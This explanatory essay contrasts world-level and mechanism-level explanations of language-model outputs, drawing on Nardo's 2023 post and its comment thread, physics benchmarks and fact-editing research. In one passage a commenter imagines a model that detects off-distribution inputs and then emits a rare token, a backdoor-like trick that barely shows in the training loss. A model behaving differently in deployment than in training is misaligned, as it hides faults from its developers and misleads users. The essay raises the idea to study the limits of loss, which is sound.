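# Explaining a language model's output by world knowledge or by the transformer mechanism

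## How a language model produces an answer, and two ways to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. There are two common ways to explain why they answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

One explanation is that Paris is the capital of France, many documents say so, and the model learned from those documents. The other is that the network split the question into pieces, turned the pieces into lists of numbers, put the numbers through many layers of arithmetic, and gave "Paris" the highest score. Both accounts can be true of the same answer. People disagree about which one explains the answer, and about which one helps predict a model's reply to a question nobody has tried yet.

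### From the question to a list of vectors

When a user types "What is the capital of France?" into a chat window, the model receives a longer text that ends with the question. The chatbot's software first adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that the user does not see. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a minimal example for this question: two sentences telling the model that it is a helpful assistant and should answer concisely and correctly, then a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question. Commercial system prompts are much longer, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had 1,700 words. Changing the system prompt can change the length or tone of the answer even though the facts about France stay the same.

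A program called a tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. The model works with the token numbers, not letters.

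Each number selects a row from a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the sizes for two fairly small open models. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers, and Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens with vectors of 5,376 numbers. The model also encodes each token's position, because otherwise "France" would be represented the same way at the start of a sentence as at the end.

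### Attention and feed-forward layers

The vectors now pass through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. This design is called the transformer, and each block has two main parts.

The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector $x_i$ at each position the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with a learned matrix. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and takes a weighted sum of the values:

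$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", most of the weight is on "chicken" and "road", because the pronoun could refer to either. Similarly, the vector at the end of the question about France can draw on the vectors for "capital" and "France". A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original 2017 transformer had eight in each block.

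The second part is a feed-forward layer, which treats each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the same at every position but differ from block to block. Both parts add their results to the vector they started from, and this running total, called the residual stream, passes through the blocks. The array of vectors keeps the same shape from the first block to the last, and only its numbers change (*The Life of a Token*, 2026). Where among these numbers the model stores a fact such as France's capital, and how it retrieves it, is a separate research question.

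### Logits, softmax and the choice of a token

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

where $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, $V$ is the vocabulary and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 when $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the word "all" takes 0.95, and at $\tau = 10$ the four come out nearly equal.

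When a prompt asks for a capital, we expect a model to give one answer a much higher probability than the others. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much lower one and "Paris" an even lower one. This order makes sense to anyone who knows that Bonn was the capital of West Germany.

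The software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which makes the output repeatable, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, which is the usual practice. The random draw hardly matters when "Paris" has nearly all the probability, but with an essay, as Wolfram notes in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, the same prompt will usually produce a different text each time. Even the short answer can vary, since a model may begin with "Paris" or with "The", as in "The capital of France is Paris". The software adds the chosen token to the end of the input and runs the whole computation again for the next one, until the model produces a special end-of-response token.

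### How training sets the weights

Nobody enters the fact about Paris into the network by hand. It gets there, in whatever form, through pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, over and over. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion adjustable numbers, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a stretch of $T$ tokens is

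$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$$

where $\hat{y}_t[w_{t+1}]$ is the probability that the model gave, at position $t$, to the token that in fact came next. Suppose a web page reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is about 4.6; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.1. An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has no term for truth. Had the page read "Lyon", the same arithmetic would have pushed "Lyon" up.

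Wolfram shows by counting that the result cannot be a giant table of which words follow which. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which makes 1.6 billion possible pairs and 60 trillion possible triples, while the web has perhaps a few hundred billion words. Most long sequences have never occurred, so the model needs regularities to estimate probabilities for text it has not met. Jurafsky and Martin list some that next-word prediction could teach, such as that roses, dahlias and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. They also list a less welcome one, that "he" tends to follow "The professor said that", which is a pattern in texts and a poor guide to a professor's gender.

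A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When an early GPT model was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples or rewards. In instruction tuning, they train it on thousands of instructions paired with responses, using the same next-token loss but computing it only on the response tokens. In preference alignment, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of the chosen one. The chosen response may still be bad. In a pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a well-known dataset, the preferred answer to a question about ketchup claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies".

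The newest stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where the model receives a reward for correct answers. Jurafsky and Martin counted three stages in their January 2026 draft and added this as the fourth in August.

### Written reasoning and tools

Developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps because each new token is added to the model's input. In one training problem, a man feeds the birds a cup of seed a day from December to February, and the model has to find the total number of cups. Once it has written "31+31+28 = 90 days", the 90 is in its input when it works out the number of cups, so it no longer needs to get from question to answer in a single pass through the network.

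A model can use tools through the same loop. In a method called ReAct, the model writes a search command, other software runs the search, and the result is added to the input as text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model must say what else, besides the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was first designed for. The model searches for the remote, learns that the program is Front Row, fails to find "Front Row", tries "Front Row (software)", and answers that the keyboard's function keys can also control it. Tools change little technically, because a search command is more text for the model to generate. They make a larger difference to explaining the answer, because the decisive fact may come from a page the software fetched a second earlier and may never have been in the training data.

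### Three kinds of explanation

A chain of causes leads from the city to the answer. The French government sits in Paris, so people write that Paris is the capital. Developers collect this text and train the model on it, which shapes the weights. The weights and the prompt together produce the answer "Paris". An explanation can focus on different parts of this chain.

A *world-level explanation* accounts for an output by facts, texts or practices in the world that the model has learned about. Two examples are "because Paris is the capital of France", which is based on a fact, and "because people answer quiz questions with just the name", which is based on a practice.

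A *mechanism-level explanation* explains the output by describing the computation inside the model, including its architecture, learned weights and division of text into tokens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a question similar to the Paris question. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, gets from "the capital of the state containing Dallas" to "Austin", and identifies an internal step that represents Texas.

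A *training-level explanation* appeals to the data and the training objective. Jurafsky and Martin give one when they write that "answers are high-probability continuations of questions", since the training data contain many lists of questions with their answers. This kind of explanation overlaps with explanation by world knowledge, because the training documents are part of the world, and with explanation by mechanism, because training on those documents produces the weights.

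One way to tell the three apart is to ask what would change the answer. If France moved its capital to Lyon tomorrow, a model without a search tool would keep answering "Paris" until its developers trained it again. If someone altered the right weights, the answer would change even though France and the documents stayed the same. Neither case settles which explanation is better. Similar questions arose earlier in cognitive science, for example in David Marr's work on levels of analysis.

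### Prediction, explanation and control

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different aims as one. Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4* lists them in its title. Predicting an output means saying beforehand what the model will write. Explaining it means saying afterwards why the model wrote it, and controlling it means getting a desired output by rewording the prompt, training the model further or changing its internal activity.

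Success at one aim does not guarantee success at another. Suppose the model in the toy vocabulary example outputs "your", which had a probability of 0.15. The logits and the random draw fully explain this output, but beforehand nobody could have predicted more than a 15 percent chance of it. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer "Paris" a hundred times can predict the next reply without knowing why the chatbot gives it. A developer can fine-tune a model to reply in French without knowing which weights changed or what they did before.

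Predictions also vary in how detailed they are. Predicting that the answer will name Paris is easier than predicting its exact wording, and predicting the probability of each token is harder still.

### Features, probes and interventions

In research on the inside of language models, a *feature* is a pattern of activity that stands for something identifiable, such as a place or a range of numbers. Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and according to Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024), the researchers found features for Alcatraz Island and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* near it.

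A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity, such as whether a text is about France. A successful probe is evidence that the information is there, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it. For this reason, Minneker (2026), in *Interpretability*, distinguishes the representational evidence that probes give from causal evidence.

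Researchers get causal evidence from an *intervention*, in which they change the model's internal activity while it runs and observe the effect on the output. Anthropic intervenes on a feature by adding a constant to the residual stream in the feature's direction, and Lindsey and colleagues did something comparable when they manipulated the Texas step. Finding a feature does not show how well it will steer the model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, Goel, Kauvar and Turner propose that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model well.

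## The 2023 argument for studying the world instead of the transformer

In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo posted *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Nardo's answer, given in the rest of the title, was to learn about the world, not about transformers. Nardo thought that AI researchers underestimated how much they could learn about GPT-4 from ordinary subject knowledge.

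### A Caesar who stays at home

Nardo's main example comes from Act II of Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Caesar's wife, Calphurnia, has a bad dream and begs him not to go to the Senate. He agrees, but Decius Brutus persuades him to go, and he calls for his robe and goes to his death. Nardo rewrote Caesar's final line so that he stays at home, and asked what GPT-4 would write next. The Roman Republic might survive for two thousand years, or Caesar might die in some other way. Nardo didn't know, but thought the way to find out was to study Shakespearean drama, Early Modern English and the politics of the late Republic. The same knowledge would help someone explain the continuation afterwards, or write a prompt that produces a particular one.

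In the play, Brutus and several other conspirators arrive just after Caesar makes up his mind, so someone who knows the scene might expect them to arrive in the changed version too and try to persuade him again. That person would also expect blank verse, and would doubt that the hero of a tragedy full of omens will survive. The attention formula is the same for both versions of the scene. We can tell from it that the changed line can affect every later token, but not how.

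However, predicting the continuation takes more than knowledge of Shakespeare. The original scene appears on many websites, so a model might reproduce the familiar text and have Caesar leave for the Senate after all. How likely that is depends on how often the scene occurs in the training data and how readily the model repeats passages that appear there many times. Nardo didn't include GPT-4's continuation in the post, so the example illustrates the claim without testing it.

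Nardo applied the same idea to word choice, asking readers why ChatGPT's response depends on which synonym the user picks. One commenter used a dictionary to show that "thin" and "skinny" differ slightly in meaning, because "skinny" suggests that someone is unattractively thin. A model trained on people's writing will probably respond to the difference, and any fluent English speaker could have guessed that without knowing what a transformer is.

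### Dataset and architecture

Nardo attributed a network's output to two causes, its training dataset and its architecture and training algorithm together. As a rule of thumb, Nardo held, knowing the dataset is far more useful for predicting the output. On this view, the way to predict what GPT-4 will do with code in the programming language Haskell is to learn Haskell, and the way to predict its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, is to learn the facts in the test. By Nardo's account, GPT-4 was trained on nearly everything ever written, so knowing its dataset amounts to knowing about the world.

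The comparison with architecture is convincing within limits. Two models with identical architectures will behave very differently if one trains on Haskell and the other on Esperanto, and we couldn't tell them apart from the architecture alone. But Nardo's division leaves out the trained weights, which the data and the training algorithm produce together. Someone who could read the weights would know what the model had learned from the data, including what it had learned wrongly. Interpretability researchers mostly look for explanations of this kind, such as the model's internal "Texas" step before it answers "Austin". The argument is therefore much stronger against someone who has only read about transformers in general than against someone who has examined the particular model. The public had no access to GPT-4's weights in 2023, which made Nardo's advice more practical than it would have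 been for an open model.

The step from the dataset to the world is weaker. Nardo's informal proof of it assumes that GPT-4 knows everything that any human knows. So if you know something that no other human knows, you also know something about GPT-4 that no other human knows, namely that GPT-4 knows it too. The premise fails for such facts, because the one person who knows them has probably never written them down where a web crawler could collect them for the training data. The proof works better for knowledge that is specialized but published. Nardo defined a Shakespeare professor as someone who has closely studied one small batch of GPT-4's training data, which is a reasonable explanation of why the professor's guesses might be good.

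Nardo also compared GPT-4 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Knowing chess tactics and strategy helps more in predicting or explaining AlphaZero's moves than knowing Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm it uses to look ahead. This seems right, but GPT-4 is a slightly different case. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, and its training rewarded winning, so knowing which moves are good helps predict what it will play. GPT-4's pretraining rewarded matching text, whether or not the text was correct. Even experts can't predict every AlphaZero move, because it plays better than any human, and a grandmaster who could reliably name its next move would play as well as it does. A grandmaster can still rule out bad moves beforehand and often explain a good one afterwards.

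At the end of the post, Nardo conceded that transformers are worth learning about. Nardo considered the architecture the best thing to study for understanding GPT-4's behaviour across all prompts, because it determines which regularities a model can learn. Nardo claimed only that studying the world is normally best for understanding the behaviour on a particular prompt. In the comments, Nardo narrowed this claim further, saying that researchers needn't study Roman history but should use the knowledge they already have and consult a specialist when it runs out.

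That reply partly meets an objection about time. A commenter estimated that learning how transformers work takes perhaps 100 hours, and that in the same time one could read about a million tokens, or 0.0002 percent of GPT-3's training set. By that estimate, studying the transformer looks like the better use of time. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that a few hundred thousand tokens of real training text would show a reader many of the habits that models pick up. People who already know a subject, such as a chemist who knows chemistry, also don't need to spend time reading about it.

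### What a low loss guarantees

Nardo supported the rule of thumb with a mathematical argument. As models get bigger, their cross-entropy loss falls and their outputs approach the distribution that generated the data. In the limit, predicting a model's outputs requires only knowing the regularities in the dataset.

To see what is right about this, write $p(w \mid c)$ for the probability that token $w$ follows context $c$ in the data, and $q(w \mid c)$ for the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss splits into two parts:

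$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[-\sum_w p(w\mid c)\log q(w\mid c)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[H(p(\cdot\mid c))\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c))\big]$$

The entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, measures how far the model's distribution $q$ is from the data distribution $p$. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit of both quantities is the nat.

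Suppose that after some phrase the data continue with "Paris" 90 percent of the time and with one other token 10 percent of the time. The entropy is 0.325 nats. A model that gives the two tokens 80 and 20 percent has a loss of 0.362 nats, and the difference of 0.037 is the KL divergence. Training can remove only the divergence. If it removed all of it, the model's probabilities would equal the data's probabilities in every context that appears there. So Nardo's limit is correct, though only for the probabilities and not the logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

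Real models stop short of the limit, and there the average matters. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_c$ weights each context by how often it occurs. Take a type of input that makes up one context in 100,000, and suppose the model's divergence on it is 10 nats. If only one next token is correct there, the model gives that token a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so it is almost certain to get it wrong. The contribution to the loss is

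$$10^{-5} \times 10 = 0.0001 \text{ nats.}$$

A model could make up for this failure by raising the probability of the correct token by about a hundredth of one percent everywhere else, and someone looking at the loss would not notice the failure. But if such inputs were as common in use as in training, a chatbot that answers a hundred million questions a day would receive a thousand of them a day.

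An interpretability researcher whom others in the thread called Ryan made the point with a stranger model. This model estimates the probability that its input comes from the pretraining data. When the estimate is below 1 in 100,000, it puts 99 percent of its probability on the rare token "Xf", and otherwise it predicts normally. On the few training texts that trigger this behavior, the correct token's probability falls by a factor of 100, which raises the loss by $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. If the estimates are well calibrated, the average loss rises by less than 0.000046 nats. But users might see "Xf" constantly, because a chat can look quite unlike a web page.

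Ordinary training wouldn't push a model towards this trick, which raises the loss slightly and has no benefit. Ryan also didn't think the point was very important for the models of 2023. The example proves only that a model with a low loss can behave bizarrely away from the training data. A more realistic worry is that the model never learned to handle some rare inputs properly, because training puts so little pressure on it to get them right.

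Caesar's changed line is a problem for the limit argument too. Nardo had just written the scene, so it was not in GPT-4's training data and carried no weight in the loss. A good model may well continue the scene much as human authors would have, but that depends on how the model generalizes. The formula doesn't guarantee it, because two models with exactly the same loss could differ on whether Caesar lives.

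Small divergences also add up over a long text. The divergence between the data and the model over a whole passage is the sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10 nats, so the model will typically give a real passage a probability about 22,000 times too low. When the model writes the text itself, an early oddity can make what follows even less like the data.

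Even a perfect match between model and data would help human forecasters less than it seems, because people are bad at predicting text. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a game in which 60 players made 18,530 guesses at the next token and got 29 percent right. GPT-3 got 49 percent on the same text. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each did no better than the rest. Much of the game is guessing filler words, so it doesn't fairly test whether a historian could foresee the plot of a scene. But it does show that someone can know a lot about the world without knowing the distribution that the loss measures.

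### Fine-tuning changes the target

The limit argument treats GPT-4 as a model of its pretraining data. Ryan pointed out that OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on example responses and human preferences, and that such training had greatly affected earlier models. Ryan guessed that the fine-tuning data, if public, would often be considerably more useful for prediction than the pretraining data.

The mathematics supports the objection. In a common form of preference training, developers maximize a reward while penalizing the model for moving away from where it started. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible model is

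$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by $3\beta$, the better-rewarded one becomes about 20 times as likely as the other. The pretraining data still matter, through $\pi_0$, but the model is no longer trained to match them. For example, a pretrained model given the altered Caesar scene would probably continue the play. A chatbot might instead remark that the user has changed the ending and ask what to do with it, which a Shakespeare scholar would have no particular reason to expect.

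Ryan didn't think this contradicted the spirit of the post, and in one sense it doesn't, because the preferences of the people who rate responses and the instructions a company gives them are also facts about the world. But they are very different from the facts Nardo recommended studying. Ryan thought that training a model to behave as desired was a hard method of control to beat for most uses, though GPT-4's users couldn't train it and had to work with prompts.

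### Tokens, web pages and glitches

Several replies agreed with Nardo about the transformer but not about what to study instead. One commenter, who had written extensively about GPT-3, thought they could replace most of what they knew about self-attention with facts about an older type of network and lose little. They attributed GPT's weaknesses in poetry and puns to how the tokenizer divides words, a method much older than the transformer. They attributed paragraphs that repeat for no reason to the conversion of web pages to plain text, which can duplicate passages and drop images. They also thought GPT-3 didn't show its working unless asked because most answers on the internet leave it out.

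Ryan gave an example of how a researcher can go wrong without this knowledge. If only the larger versions of a GPT model can complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researcher might wrongly conclude that smaller models can't store facts. But in the web text these models trained on, knowing the Eiffel Tower's location lowers the loss much less than knowing, say, which team Tom Brady plays for, so a small model's limited capacity is better used on football.

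These replies support Nardo's argument against someone who studies attention, but they also distinguish the dataset from the world, which Nardo had treated as the same thing. The Eiffel Tower is far more famous than its frequency in a particular collection of web text would suggest, and only an expert on web crawling would know which images were lost when a page was converted to plain text. These are training-level explanations. The tokenizer belongs with the mechanism, even though it has nothing to do with attention.

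Another commenter, who broadly agreed with the post, listed cases where understanding the transformer does help: when a model gets stuck repeating itself, when it handles rhymes and puns badly, and when its input contains a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that triggers strange behaviour. Willison (2023) described one in GPT-4. The model wrote "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" when asked to repeat the string " davidjl", with a space in front. The string has its own token, probably because a Reddit user with a similar name had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum for counting. Knowing about that user helps explain why the token exists, but it would not have led anyone to predict outputs such as "jspb".

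### What "Paris" leaves unexplained

The example of France's capital comes from this thread. The user skybrian agreed that literary terms and other terms about the world are useful for people who can't see inside a chatbot, but didn't want to settle for "fan theories" of what it is doing. Nardo answered that the best explanation for ChatGPT saying "Paris" is that Paris is the capital of France. The exchange also appears in *All of skybrian's Comments + Replies*.

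skybrian found this unsatisfying because it left so many other questions open. Does the model represent which cities are near each other? Which capitals does it get wrong, and why? Does it keep track of the fact that countries sometimes move their capitals? Knowing the right answer tells you what a model will say only if you assume that it never makes mistakes. skybrian compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was in fact reading the reactions of the people around it. "Because two and three make five" would have predicted Hans's taps very well as long as someone nearby knew the answer.

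The objection is a good one, but it applies to some world-level explanations more than others. Many mistakes have causes in the world. If a model said that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the obvious explanation would be that many people think so and some of them write it down. We can also find out which capitals a model gets wrong by asking it for all of them, without looking inside. But we can't predict from the fact that Paris is the capital of France whether the model will still answer correctly when the question is worded unusually. To predict that, it helps to know how the model stores and retrieves the fact, which researchers have since studied directly. Another commenter saw no need to choose between the two kinds of explanation, and cited David Marr's view that a complex system needs descriptions at several levels.

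### Asking an expert

Nardo advised consulting a specialist. To predict GPT-4's answer to a question in organic chemistry, for example, Nardo would ask an organic chemist, and would also ask the chemist why the model got a question wrong or what prompt would get it right. Nardo didn't expect this to last, suggesting that models in 2023 were perhaps the most human they would ever be and that the phase in which everyone had something to contribute would run roughly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5.

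*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test in physics. It contains 50 unpublished research calculations, with reference solutions, from specialists in fields from fluid mechanics to holography. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and each answer is easy to check and hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars. Without web search, it got 46.

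Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Anyone who had followed Nardo's advice on those problems and predicted that the model would give the specialists' original answer would have been wrong.

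Faulty answer keys are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. Benchmark errors accounted for 63 percent of the apparent model errors they examined.

This weakens the advice to ask an expert, but not the world-level view behind it, because the expert was only a stand-in for the facts. When the physicist made a mistake and the model didn't, the model's answer still followed from the physics, and "because that is what the equations imply" was still a good explanation of it. If anything, the corrected solutions support the world-level view, since the physics predicted the output better than the physicist did. But nobody can use a fact to predict the model's answer until someone has worked that fact out correctly, even if it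 can explain the answer afterwards.

Suppose a physicist predicts a model's answers to a set of problems by solving the problems. The physicist gets 90 percent right and the model gets 98 percent right, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The physicist's answer will then match the model's about 88 percent of the time. In about five-sixths of the mismatches, the physicist is wrong and the model is right. Improving the model further hardly helps the physicist's predictions, because the physicist's own accuracy now limits them.

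With weaker systems, the specialist is still useful. One of the problems concerns a black string in four dimensions, and the closest published paper treats the five-dimensional case. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without adapting them. A physicist who knows the paper could have warned of this mistake beforehand and could certainly explain it afterwards, as Nardo said of the chemist. Other failures had nothing to do with physics. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no valid answer to one problem because it kept hitting its output token limit, although it solved the same problem without web search. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once under each condition, so some of these failures might not happen again.

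Nardo's forecast has held up fairly well for calculations of this type. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, just after the range Nardo gave, and specialists could no longer reliably predict its answers. The study included no earlier OpenAI model, so it can't show whether the change came before or after GPT-5.5. skybrian had suggested elsewhere that imitating game transcripts stops getting harder at some point, so superhuman play needs training that rewards winning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers similarly rewards the correct answer, even where most people would write a wrong one. This makes a model's answers about physics harder to predict from the dataset and easier to predict from the physics itself.

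The change hasn't reached every part of the subject. In *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce and extend published work in theoretical physics, models completed many individual derivations, but calculation errors and missing arguments kept them from complete solutions. Tools removed many of the calculation errors, but conceptual errors stayed at about the same level, so a physicist reading the output would still have many errors to correct. Chandra and colleagues also found, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked to invent new problems tend to dwell on details a physicist would find uninteresting. A physicist who tried to predict those problems by asking what a good physicist would want to know would probably guess wrong, though not because the model was better at physics.

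## Recalling a fact: the capital of France

Nardo explained the answer "Paris" by saying that Paris is the capital of France. This is a good explanation only if the model would have answered differently had the capital been different. France is a poor test case, because its capital hasn't changed since the web began and almost everyone who mentions it gets it right. Kazakhstan and Turkey are better test cases.

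### The fact and the texts about it

In March 2019 Kazakhstan renamed its capital, Astana, as Nur-Sultan, and in September 2022 it changed the name back. A model without a search tool whose training data end in 2018 would have given the capital as "Astana" throughout. Its answer would have become wrong in 2019 and correct again in 2022, although the model had not changed. Someone who explained the answer today by the city's current name would be citing a fact that had no influence on the model. The model answers "Astana" because that was the city's name before 2019 and people used it in the text the model was trained on.

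The answer is harder to predict if the training data runs up to 2021. "Nur-Sultan" was the correct name then, but only about two years of text would use it, compared with two decades of text for "Astana". An answer that gives both names is quite possible. Someone who knows the history of Kazakhstan would suspect that the model's answer might be unreliable, but couldn't be sure which name it would give.

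Turkey's capital is Ankara, but Istanbul is far larger and better known, and people often mistake it for the capital. We expect a model to answer "Ankara" even if it was trained on far more text about Istanbul, because the question contains the word "capital", and texts that discuss Turkey's capital, such as encyclopedias and quiz sheets, mostly name Ankara. A model that simply picked the city that occurs most often near the word "Turkey" would probably answer "Istanbul".

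A model can still learn a mistake if enough of its training texts repeat it. Suppose 40 percent of the texts that name a certain country's capital wrongly give its largest city. A model that matched its data perfectly would give that city a probability of 0.4. Software that always picks the most probable token would not output the mistake, while software that samples at a temperature of 1 would output it in two answers out of five. If the mistaken share rose to 60 percent, always picking the most probable token would produce the mistake every time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) classify such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and note that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions.

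In *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a dialogue from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, Owain compares a model's immediate answer to a vote among the training documents that resemble the question. Fine-tuning for accuracy then gives more weight to documents that look like reliable sources. In the example with 60 percent mistaken texts, suppose each correct text counts three times as much as a mistaken one. For every 100 texts, the vote is then 120 to 60 in favor of the correct city, which gives it a probability of two thirds. Owain offers this as a simplification, since models also answer questions whose answers appear in no document.

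"Because Paris is the capital of France" therefore works as an explanation as long as most writers got the capital right and it hasn't changed since they wrote.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024, philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for the truth. They include correct answers. In their view, a chatbot either has no intentions, and so can't intend to convey the truth, or has intentions that come from its design, which is meant to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. The chatbot would then answer "Paris" because a person would write that, whether or not it is true.

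This doesn't work as an objection to the world-level explanation. A printed atlas has no concern for truth either, yet it marks Paris as a capital because Paris is one and the mapmakers checked. Similarly, most people who write about capitals try to get them right, so a model trained to predict their text will give answers that depend on the facts. The Glasgow philosophers accept part of this, since they allow that true sentences will be more likely than false ones if people are more accurate than chance. In Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a researcher replies that the charge misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one.

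Their account of the design is also out of date. Developers now fine-tune models for factual accuracy and reward correct answers, which gives a model's output a second connection to the facts, at least where somebody can check them.

The objection is much stronger when the texts don't contain the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting, and it completed them with "Pickleball". This answer does depend only on what would sound right, because the sentence needs a sport and no fact about Michael Batkin explains the choice of pickleball.

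### Rewriting a fact in the weights

The model's weights are the only link between its training texts and its answer, so they must contain the fact in some form. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, asks what it would mean for a model to know that Paris is the capital of France. The model has no database containing that sentence, but Budding thinks it may have what the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge, which is more than a habit of giving the right answer. Tacit knowledge requires a single internal structure that is responsible for all the answers that depend on the same fact.

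Two networks could both complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris", even if one has memorized the sentences separately and the other produces both answers through a shared component. Intervening on the networks can distinguish them, because changing the shared component changes both answers, while changing one memorized sentence does not affect the other.

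Kevin Meng and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022 on GPT-J, an early open model. According to Budding, they corrupted the model's internal activity until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activity piece by piece to find out which pieces brought the answer back. This method, called causal tracing, pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. For the Eiffel Tower, they made the edit at the last token of the name, "Tower".

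Meng and colleagues built on earlier work by Mor Geva and colleagues, who had described a feed-forward layer as a memory of keys and values. In the formula for the layer, the key is the vector $k = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)$, which depends on the subject, and the value is $kW_2$, which carries properties of the subject such as its location. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one needs a new value $v_*$ for the tower's key $k_*$. The simplest change to the weights that achieves this is

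$$\hat W_2 = W_2 + \frac{k_*^\top\,(v_* - k_*W_2)}{k_*k_*^\top}.$$

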